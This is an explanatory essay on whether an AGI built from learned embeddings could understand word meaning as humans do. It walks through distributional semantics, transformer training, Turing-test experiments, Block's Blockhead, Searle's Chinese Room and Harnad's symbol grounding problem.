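# Whether an AGI Trained on Embeddings Could Grasp Meaning as Humans Do

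## What the question asks, and how a model learns embeddings

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using a very large set of numbers fitted to examples. It represents each word or piece of a word as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, also called a vector, learned in training rather than taken from a dictionary or set by a programmer. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system could understand language. The disagreement is hardest to settle for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has no obvious gaps in ability and uses words as competently as people do. Would such a system grasp what words mean in the way humans do, and what could show that it did?

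### What the word AGI assumes

An AGI here means a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly defined it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition like his is not really general, since it leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. The omission matters for the question about meaning because a system could qualify as an AGI without ever having touched, tasted or walked around anything.

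*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted cognitive domains, taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and deliberately excludes motor skill and touch. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both at zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores date from October 2025. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) recounts how researchers have argued since GPT-4 about whether language models already count as generally intelligent. The question about meaning does not depend on the outcome of that debate, because it assumes that the AGI exists.

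GPT-5's reading and writing score does bear on the question. The model earned full marks in that domain, which includes comprehension of connected text, while falling far short of AGI overall. So tests of human reading comprehension already fail to distinguish machine from human, even though the machine is still far from AGI.

If we assume the system is a full AGI, ordinary tests of understanding cannot by themselves settle whether it grasps meaning as humans do. Adults judge that a child understands "kitten" when she applies the word to the right animals, can say roughly what a kitten is, and does not expect one to work like a machine. The AGI can do the equivalent, in conversation or from pictures, as well as any adult. Anyone who still doubts its understanding has to point to something other than its performance: how the performance came about, what happens inside the system, what its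 words are connected to, or whether it experiences anything. People who consider these factors irrelevant also have to explain why. Even the scored definition of AGI leaves some of this open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether performance in response to prompts is enough to qualify as AGI.

### Vectors from the company words keep

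The idea that a list of numbers could capture anything about meaning rests on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris set it out in 1954, and in 1957 another linguist, J. R. Firth, summarised it in the much-quoted line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, traces the philosophical background to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and the idea of placing meanings in a geometric space to the psychologist Charles Osgood and his co-workers in 1957. Linguists at first analysed the contexts of words by hand. Digitised text and faster computers later made the analysis automatic.

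Suppose a program counts how often each of three words appears near "purrs", "fur" and "engine" in a collection of text.

| | purrs | fur | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| kitten | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector: cat is (8, 6, 0), kitten is (6, 5, 0) and truck is (0, 1, 9). The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which for vectors **a** and **b** is

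cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For cat and kitten, the top is 8×6 + 6×5 + 0×0 = 78 and the lengths are 10 and about 7.81, so the cosine is 78/78.1, or about 0.999. For cat and truck, the top is 6 and truck's length is about 9.06, so the cosine is about 0.07. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and with counts like these, 0 means the words share none of the listed contexts. Dividing by the lengths removes their effect on the comparison, so it does not matter that "cat" is the more common word.

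The program rates "cat" as more similar to "kitten" than to "truck" without any information about animals or vehicles. But the score of 0.999 doesn't show that a kitten is a young cat, since two synonyms could score the same. More columns help with this. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) describes a more realistic version that uses the thousand most common words in Wikipedia as columns and counts how often each appears within five words of the target word.

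The distributional hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger reading, and much of the later argument depends on which one a writer has in mind. As Boleda presents it, Harris's claim is that similarity in meaning leads words to appear in similar contexts, so researchers can infer meanings from contexts. On this weaker reading, distribution is evidence of meaning. Few people would deny that, since readers work out unfamiliar words from context all the time. On the stronger reading, meaning consists in distribution. The success of word vectors supports the weaker reading and is compatible with the stronger one, but doesn't establish it.

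### From counting to predicting

Count vectors are long and mostly zeros. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his co-workers published word2vec, which learns short, dense vectors by prediction. In one version, the program takes a word, such as "cookies" in a sentence about cookies left on a table, and tries to predict the words near it. It then moves the vectors of words that occur together closer to each other and moves the vectors of randomly paired words apart. Current language models extend the same idea to whole passages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in detail.

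A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, to keep the number of distinct units manageable. For example, it might split "Leiden is beautiful in summer" into "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in" and "summer". A common way to build the vocabulary of tokens is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a large table of numbers, and that row is the token's starting vector. The numbers are random before training.

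The vectors for a passage next go through a stack of layers. Most of today's models are transformers, a design from 2017 whose central operation is called attention. For each token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to form an average of the values. In matrix form this is

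Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the key vectors, dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Several attention operations run side by side in each layer, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. The next layer repeats the procedure on the result. In a model that generates text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

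This is why "the embedding of a word" can mean either the word's starting vector or its vector in context. The starting vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, whether the word refers to money or rivers. Boleda likens these starting vectors to the model's lexicon. By the upper layers, "bank" has different vectors in "she withdrew money from the bank" and "the swimmer sat on the river bank", because each vector now includes information from the words before it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives another example, "play" in "the children play" and "theatrical play". The objection that one point in space could never hold everything a word means applies only to the lexicon. The vectors in context are better candidates for anything like a concept in use.

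After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given "the cat sat on the", a partly trained model might give "mat" a probability of 0.2. If the text does continue with "mat", the error is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. If the probability had been 0.5, the error would have been about 0.69. A procedure called backpropagation works out whether raising or lowering each number in the model would reduce the error, and the training program moves all of them slightly in that direction. This changes the starting vectors as well as the numbers that control attention. The program then moves on to the next token. After training, the model generates text by picking a token according to its own probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again.

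Next-token prediction covers many tasks. Schüle notes that completing "what is the capital of France?" requires a fact, and that completing a request to put "sea otter" into French requires a translation. Still, the error depends only on which token came next, so whatever a model learns about France or otters at this stage, it learns because that helped it predict tokens. The amount of text is also enormous. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text used for its model Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens, whereas Kennington gives a few million words as the current estimate of what a child has heard by the time it starts to speak.

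### What current training adds

The training described so far is the first stage, called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text but is not much use as an assistant, so developers fine-tune it on chosen examples of instructions and good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second model on people's preferences between answers so that it can score responses. They use these scores to adjust the language model's numbers, making high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can replace the human judge by checking whether an answer is correct or code compiles and returning a reward accordingly. Developers also fine-tune models to use tools. The model writes a command, and surrounding software runs the search or code and returns the result as further input.

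Engineers can also convert patches of an image, frames of video or segments of sound into vectors, which the layers process alongside the vectors for words. A model that takes such input is called multimodal. Anthropic's summary lists more than a billion images for Claude Opus 5, and no video or audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists audio and video as well. Robotics supplies another kind of material. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is a model with additional training on tasks that require spatial and physical reasoning. It accepts text, images, video and sound but outputs text, so another component has to move the robot.

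A model trained on embeddings may therefore have learned from more than text, as today's leading models have, and an argument that assumes text-only training does not apply directly to them. Schüle holds that tuning a model to human preferences leaves its core semantic abilities largely unchanged, since earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it, though he acknowledges that others disagree. His argument concerns adjustments to a model's output, and is no reason to expect that training on a billion photographs, or rewarding code that works, would also change little. Such training may supply grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol or vector to something beyond other symbols or vectors. A sceptic can answer that a photograph also reaches the model as a list of numbers, and Kennington adds that images make up only a small part of the physical experience from which people derive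 meaning.

### "Meaning" and "as humans do"

Kennington often asks his students what the word "red" means. One says it is a colour, another mentions wavelengths, and none of them can explain how they know which things are red, although small children pick out red things easily. Part of the difficulty is that "meaning" covers several things that usually occur together in people.

One is reference, the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. "Red" applies to ripe tomatoes and fire engines. In Boleda's example, when she said "the cat is sleeping" one afternoon, she was talking about one particular cat, Lola. A model might know a lot about cats in general but have no connection to Lola.

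"Red" also has a conceptual role, the part a concept plays in inference and in relation to other concepts. Red is a colour, it is closer to orange than to blue, and a surface that is red all over is not green. Two expressions can have the same reference but different roles, as in the logician Gottlob Frege's 1892 example of the morning star and the evening star. Both expressions refer to Venus, but a person can understand both without knowing that they refer to the same object, so understanding them must involve more than the object they refer to. Frege called this additional element sense, and conceptual role is one later account of what it might be.

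Meaning may also involve felt, or phenomenal, experience, such as what it is like to see red. Some philosophers would not count this as part of a word's meaning, since two speakers can communicate well about red things without comparing what they see. Others think a being with no such experience would lack something essential to the concept of red.

The phrase "as humans do" is just as ambiguous. It might require only the same content, so that the machine's concept of a cat covers the same animals and supports the same conclusions as a person's. It might also require the same structure, with the machine's concepts organised as they are in a human mind. A map and a list of directions can lead to the same house, though they present the route differently. Matching structure doesn't guarantee matching content either. Reordering the columns of the small table above, or rotating the whole space,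 leaves every cosine the same, so the pattern of similarities does not by itself determine what the vectors are about.

On the most demanding reading, an AGI would need to have the same kind of mental state as a person who understands a sentence. That state means something to the person whether or not anyone else interprets it, which philosophers call intrinsic meaning. John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment addresses this reading. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

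The assumption of AGI is much stronger evidence of understanding on some of these readings than on others. If a system matches people on almost every cognitive task, it is hard to deny that its concepts play much the same role in inference as human concepts do. Equal performance is weaker evidence that the system is organised similarly inside, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Whether equal performance is any evidence of experience depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

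## The view that successful use is enough

The simplest answer is that an AGI grasps what words mean if it uses them as well as people do. On this view, understanding a word is an ability, like swimming, and people show that they have it by how they use the word. An AGI that could do everything with "kitten" that a competent adult can would therefore understand the word because, according to the view, understanding involves no further fact.

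### Understanding as mastery of a technique

The view owes most to Wittgenstein's later work, above all *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which compares understanding to being able to do something and describes understanding a language as mastery of a technique. Wittgenstein argues that having the right thing happen in one's mind, such as thinking of a formula, is not enough for understanding, because a person could think of the formula and still apply it wrongly. In his example, a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers by adding two writes it correctly up to 1000 and then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. A second formula explaining how to apply the first would not help, because he could misapply that one too.

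The argument also applies to mental pictures. A picture of a kitten does not settle whether the word that goes with it means "kitten", "cat" or "pet", since that depends on how the person uses the picture. By the same reasoning, nobody could discover whether a model understands a word by examining its embedding in isolation. An embedding is just a list of numbers, as sceptics say, but the formula in the pupil's mind is also just a string of symbols, and in both cases understanding depends on how they are used.

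Even on this view, a single right answer does not prove understanding, since a pupil can guess the next number. Wittgenstein was also not simply reducing the mind to behaviour. *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness* (2025), a study of his published and unpublished writings, holds that "behaviourist" and similar labels do not do him justice.

Wittgenstein also meant more by "use" than producing suitable sentences. In one example, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. He called such activities language-games, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies his ideas to language models, stresses that they make sense only within a "form of life", the shared patterns of human activity and response. He argued that nobody could give a sign a meaning in complete privacy, because nothing would then distinguish using it correctly from merely seeming to.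 If meaning was never hidden inside anyone's head, an AGI is not missing a hidden ingredient, but it may lack a place in the human activities that give words their use. It can advise, translate and take instructions, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether doing so counts as taking part in these activities or only as supplying text for people who do.

### Turing's game and the criteria for passing it

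Alan Turing took a similar position in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To the objection that a machine might say the right things without any thought or feeling behind them, he replied that the same doubt applies to other people, since the only way to be certain that someone else thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, he wrote, people politely assume that everyone thinks.

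Turing also explained how questioning could reveal understanding. In his example, an oral examiner asks the author of a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day whether "a spring day" would have done as well. The author says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the author answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that examiners already use such questions to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the often-quoted standard of fooling 30% of interrogators after five minutes comes from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion for passing.

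*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, written around the end of 2022, turns these ideas into criteria for transformer models. It adopts the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock's idea that intelligence is at root a skill, marked by flexibility with new inputs and tasks. A flexible system has to learn by itself how to adapt to them, rather than rigidly reproduce what it has memorized or rely on shallow rules of thumb. The paper also adopts Charles Taylor's distinction between a word being right for what it describes and being a signal that gets results. On this account, a system understands a language if it has the general flexibility and can perform genuinely linguistic functions at or near the human level.

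The paper concludes that the models of the time did not yet understand language but came surprisingly close, and that later systems of the same kind probably would. Its evidence includes two sets of comprehension tasks on which models had already passed the human baseline, though it warns that such scores do not guarantee equal performance in ordinary communication. It also describes a part of the original transformer that apparently learned to link pronouns to the words they stand for without being designed to. The paper rejects the objections that models lack experience, links to the world or brain-like causes, because it holds that these objections demand more than linguistic understanding requires.

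By these criteria, an AGI with no obvious gaps in ability would understand language, but many followers of Wittgenstein would deny this. The paper concedes in a footnote that most Wittgenstein scholars may disagree with it, since they think understanding involves being answerable to norms in a way that, in practice, only humans are. The view that use is enough therefore develops one side of Wittgenstein's thought, and its defenders need their own arguments for leaving out the other.

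### What interrogators could tell apart

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported the first rigorous evidence that current models pass Turing's game. The main experiment, whose results first appeared in 2025, had 284 participants, of whom 126 were undergraduates in San Diego and 158 came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person, so 50% means interrogators did no better than guessing.

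The researchers tested some models with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they tested the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They analyzed 1,023 games.

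| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt significantly more often than they chose the actual human. They were still often fooled in longer conversations. In a replication with 205 participants and compulsory 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a small Finnish study that points the same way. The researchers expected Finnish language and culture to give a model away, but in 36 games their judges reached 17 correct final verdicts, 16 incorrect ones and three undecided.

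These results are weaker evidence about meaning than they first appear. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona prompt as without it, and a paragraph about slang is unlikely to have doubled its grasp of English. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and a witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won partly because they made mistakes like a person.

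A defender of the use view can accept all of this, because five minutes of small talk is a poor sample of what someone who understands a language can do. Turing's oral examiner asks much more probing questions about the poem. The assumed AGI could answer those too, in conversations as long as any human could manage.

### The same inference that people make about each other

The most prominent recent argument from performance relies on a wide range of evidence rather than a single test. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that people judge whether someone understands something by how she acts, what she says and how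 she deals with problems, not by looking into her brain.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. Suppose a student solves unfamiliar problems, explains her solutions and notices when a question makes no sense. Understanding explains this better than luck or memorised answers would. No single observation is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. If a machine performs as well on as wide a range of tasks, the argument goes, understanding should be the best explanation there too, unless someone can identify a relevant difference. Johnson, reporting on the article for the authors' university, describes three levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as gold medals in academic olympiads, and revolutionary discovery. Chen and his co-authors hold that leading models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

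They also answer several objections that bear on meaning. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The reply is partly that human intelligence must also extract structure from correlations, and the blog post *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or artificial…”* takes its title from this reply. The objection also predicts failure on new problems, so success on them counts against it. If a critic drops the prediction and says that a parrot could solve any problem, the comparison with parrots no longer explains much.

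Their answer about world models is less convincing. Against critics who say that models have no internal representation of the physical world, they argue that having a world model only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, such as what would happen to the water if someone tipped over a full glass. Ali Hasan, commenting on the Daily Nous post, objects that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room and that they do not address the conflict. The man with the rulebook could give correct answers about the glass in Chinese. Defining a world model by the answers it supports will therefore persuade only people who already think that use is enough.

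The authors point out that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his being able to move. Will Conner, another commenter, replies that Hawking did have a body, and that the usual argument for embodiment is about feedback from an environment. Hawking had also learned his first language as an able-bodied child. His case shows that someone can keep using words well with little movement, but it does not show what a person needs in order to learn what words mean.

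Other critics point to things that text leaves out. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues that judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they never put in their written opinions, so models trained on those opinions reason more like law students than like judges. Another participant answers that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Leiter's example is also about poor performance, so it doesn't apply to an AGI that predicts judges' decisions as well as an experienced lawyer does.

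### Whether humans and models are comparable black boxes

A stronger reply accepts that language models perform well but disputes that this shows they understand. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous post, points out that an inference to the best explanation must take account of everything we know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an item in a grocery store is a fruit. If she learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitation fruit, and that the store might stock it, a glance would no longer be enough. We know that other people have human brains and learned to speak much as we did, and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text. Maudlin says he would find intelligence more plausible in a silicon-based alien that behaved the same way, since it would presumably have evolved.

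Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Chen and his co-authors treat humans and models as two black boxes and compare their outputs, but Vannacci considers this symmetry fictitious. Nobody fully understands the mechanisms of the human mind, and we have no way to explain human cognitive behaviour without appealing to understanding. He thinks the statistical optimisation of token prediction is enough to explain a language model's behaviour without that appeal. To establish general intelligence, researchers would need evidence of behaviour that this known mechanism could not fully account for.

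As stated, this standard is too strict. If neuroscientists could explain every sentence a person utters by the activity of her neurons, that would not show that she had never understood any of them. A mechanistic explanation and an explanation in terms of understanding can both be true. We also cannot infer much about what a model learned in order to predict tokens from the fact that developers trained it to predict them. Leon Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) adds the Wittgensteinian point that people cannot list strict rules for their own use of words either, so human language is itself a black box.

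Maudlin's version survives these replies because it only requires that we count a system's origins as evidence. Humanlike remarks about love or summer evenings are poor evidence of understanding in a system trained on millions of such remarks. Solving a new problem is better evidence, since there is no remark to copy. But Maudlin does not say which differences from humans matter, and when a commenter asked whether any performance could ever convince him by itself, he said no. He based this answer on an old thought experiment about a machine that gives all the right answers without understanding them.

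*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the same article, suggests that part of the dispute has no single answer. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense but not in another. "Understanding" may also be a mix of abilities, though that would not help in judging a machine that seems to have all of them but has none.

### Blockhead

Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and other philosophers later named it Blockhead. A conversation of limited length can begin with only a finite number of typed messages. In Block's example, programmers list them all and store one sensible reply to each. They then list every message that could come next, store a reply to each of those, and continue until the time limit. During the conversation, the machine looks up everything typed so far and prints the stored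 reply. If the programmers have chosen well, it will pass a Turing test of that length on any subject, including the sonnet.

Yet the machine only searches a list. A programmer worked out years earlier why a winter's day would be an unflattering comparison. Block concluded that all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. If he is right, Blockhead and a person could give equally good replies to every possible question within the limit, yet only the person would understand the words, because the two produce their replies differently. Block argued that some processes, including this one, are the wrong kind, but not that the right kind must be brainlike.

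The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose an interrogator had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn. Thirty turns would allow 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin calls this true but beside the point. He is right if the claim is that understanding simply is successful use, because a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too. But the size of the table matters to Chen and his co-authors' argument, because they treat performance as evidence of understanding. If no table could produce such conversations in the actual universe, a system that produces them must be doing something other than looking up replies, and it may be understanding. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can perform well without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models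 are unintelligent, which the two sides dispute.

Defenders can also say that Blockhead never had the ability in question. Mastery of a technique is open-ended. Someone who understands "kitten" can keep applying the word to new cases, whereas Blockhead's table contains no replies beyond its last stored turn. The criteria for transformer models described above also exclude memorization, and all of Blockhead's replies are memorized.

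Block can respond by making the table longer. A person has a finite number of conversations in a lifetime, and a long enough table could match all of them, including sensible replies to a word coined that morning. Its replies would then look as flexible as a person's. To deny that the table understands, the defender has to say that flexibility depends on how a system produces its replies. The system must work out answers to new questions using abilities it also uses elsewhere, instead of retrieving answers that someone else worked out. This requirement is reasonable and close to what Wittgenstein meant by mastery, but it concerns what happens inside the system. The claim that no further fact separates grasp from good use is therefore too strong.

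A more modest version of the view still does not require a brain, a body or conscious experience. On this version, grasping a word's meaning is having a general ability to use it, and wide-ranging success is normally good evidence of that ability. An AGI that fits in a data centre cannot contain Block's table, and research on how trained models work internally is also evidence against treating them as lookup tables. But the AGI might still rely on a very large collection of narrower shortcuts, each working for a limited range of questions. Defenders of the modest version need to show that its answers come from a more general ability.

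## The view that form alone cannot yield meaning

Even if the AGI's answers come from a general ability, and not from a table or a collection of shortcuts, some critics would still deny that it grasps what its words mean. The form of language is the part anyone can observe, such as marks on a page, sounds or the bytes in a file. These critics hold that a system that has only ever worked with form cannot learn meaning from it, however skilfully it handles it.

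### A man with a rulebook

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), a response to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying, the program could infer that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't include that detail. Advocates of what Searle called strong AI claimed that such a program literally understands the story. He had no objection to weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

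Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He follows rules written in English to choose which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese.

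The argument has four premises:

1. A computer program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow the rules of any program by hand, including one that answers like a native speaker.
3. That person would not understand Chinese by following them.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

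It follows that running the right program is not enough for understanding. In Searle's words, the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

Searle rejected only the claim that a system understands simply because it runs a certain program. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded human beings as machines that do. He held that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that whether some other material could have the same powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry.

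The argument also bears on Turing's point that we know other people think only from how they behave. Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The man in the room can give correct answers in both English and Chinese, but he knows from his own case that he understands only the English.

The man in Searle's Chinese room could do the arithmetic on embeddings by hand and learn no more Chinese from it, even though vectors are not arbitrary in the way written words are. The words "cat" and "kitten" look nothing alike, but their vectors are similar. Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, and replaced it with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts his reply to researchers who put their hopes in neural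 networks, which was to imagine a "Chinese gym" full of people following rules. In his view, neither the people nor the gym would understand Chinese.

### Whether the whole room understands

The systems reply is an objection to the fourth premise. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The system as a whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, because his role is that of a computer's processor, and nobody claimed that the processor understands Chinese by itself.

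Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. This last step is not valid, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Her visual system works out distances by comparing the images from her two eyes, even if she doesn't know how to do that calculation. Similarly, a system in the man's head might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

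Searle anticipated this version of the reply too. He wrote that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man notices, and the dispute is about whether the system has an understanding that he doesn't notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness may hold that a program can create understanding without consciousness. On that view, the man's lack of any sense of understanding is even weaker evidence that the system doesn't understand.

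The scale of the calculation also makes the intuition unreliable. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, contains 405 billion learned numbers, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each. At one multiplication per second, the man would need nearly 13,000 years per token. Nobody has reliable intuitions about this process, even if it may seem obvious that a man shuffling papers for an afternoon creates no second mind. Searle could say that speed makes no difference in principle, but he would need an argument for that, because the example only supplies an intuition.

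The systems reply therefore succeeds as an objection, but it doesn't show that the system understands. Searle was right that the reply's supporters had no reason to credit the system with understanding except its performance, so they still face the difficulties of arguing from performance.

### A camera and a pair of legs

According to the robot reply, manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning because a computer also needs causal contact with things, which putting it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs would supply. On this view, the argument holds for a program on its own but does not extend to a machine connected to the world.

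Searle imagined the man from his Chinese room inside a robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises the point by saying that the sense organs supply "just more Chinese". Sceptics raise the same objection to training models on photographs.

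Searle's answer to the robot reply is weaker than his answer to the systems reply. As Harnad (2025) explains in *Language writ large*, a computation is the same whoever carries it out, so the man in the room can become the whole chatbot by running its program. He cannot become the whole robot this way, because its camera and legs are not computations. He is only part of the robot, so his ignorance of what the symbols stand for shows little about the rest of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the robot reply with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to something because of a causal link to it. That link could exist whether or not the man knew about it.

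The robot reply therefore survives Searle's answer, but it does not show that an AGI trained only on text could grasp meaning. It also leaves open how much contact with the world, and what kind, would be enough.

### The dictionary merry-go-round

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the Chinese Room into a question that researchers might be able to answer, which he called the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him asking how the interpretation of symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The words in a printed book mean something only because readers understand them, and the same might be true of the symbols in a computer.

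Harnad's example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Similarly, an English dictionary might define "kitten" as a young cat, "cat" as a small domestic feline, and "feline" as an animal of the cat family. A person who knows none of these words could follow the definitions forever, on what Harnad called a merry-go-round, without learning what any of them means. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the harder case of learning Chinese this way as a first language. Such a learner has nothing to start from, whereas an adult who already speaks English could at least guess based on what people usually talk about.

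Not every word needs its own connection to the world. Someone who already knows "young" and "cat" can learn "kitten" from its definition. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a learner must know by some other means before definitions can supply the rest, and suggests that the other means is probably direct experience through the senses and bodily movement. In 1990, Harnad proposed connecting symbols to two kinds of non-symbolic representation. One preserves how things look, sound or feel, and the other picks out the features that members of a category share.

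Harnad's position was less sweeping than Searle's. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains, the Chinese Room targets neural networks as well as programs with explicit rules, while Harnad's original problem concerned only symbolic AI. He thought it could be solved, and his solution used neural networks. But adding a neural network does not solve the problem if the network has only received text.

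A language model is also in a better position than the person with the dictionary. It learns from trillions of tokens in which people describe, explain and argue about things, and it fits the patterns in this text together instead of looking up one definition after another. Philosophers who think meaning lies in relations among concepts reply that a rich enough pattern of these relations could be sufficient. Harnad disagrees, so he has to explain why models without grounding do so well.

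### Why ungrounded models do so well

In a 2025 paper written as a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad says that ChatGPT does not understand, but adds that nobody understands how it does what it does. He distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. T2 is Turing's original test of conversation. T3 also requires a system to match what people can do with their senses and bodies and to connect its words to those abilities, so an AGI might pass T2 without passing T3.

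The grounding problem applies only to content words such as "cat", which have referents. Function words such as "if" have only rules of use. Harnad estimates that content words make up at least 95% of the vocabulary. People ground some content words directly, as when they learn to recognise and interact with cats. They learn others indirectly, from descriptions that use words they have already grounded, but a language model has only the descriptions.

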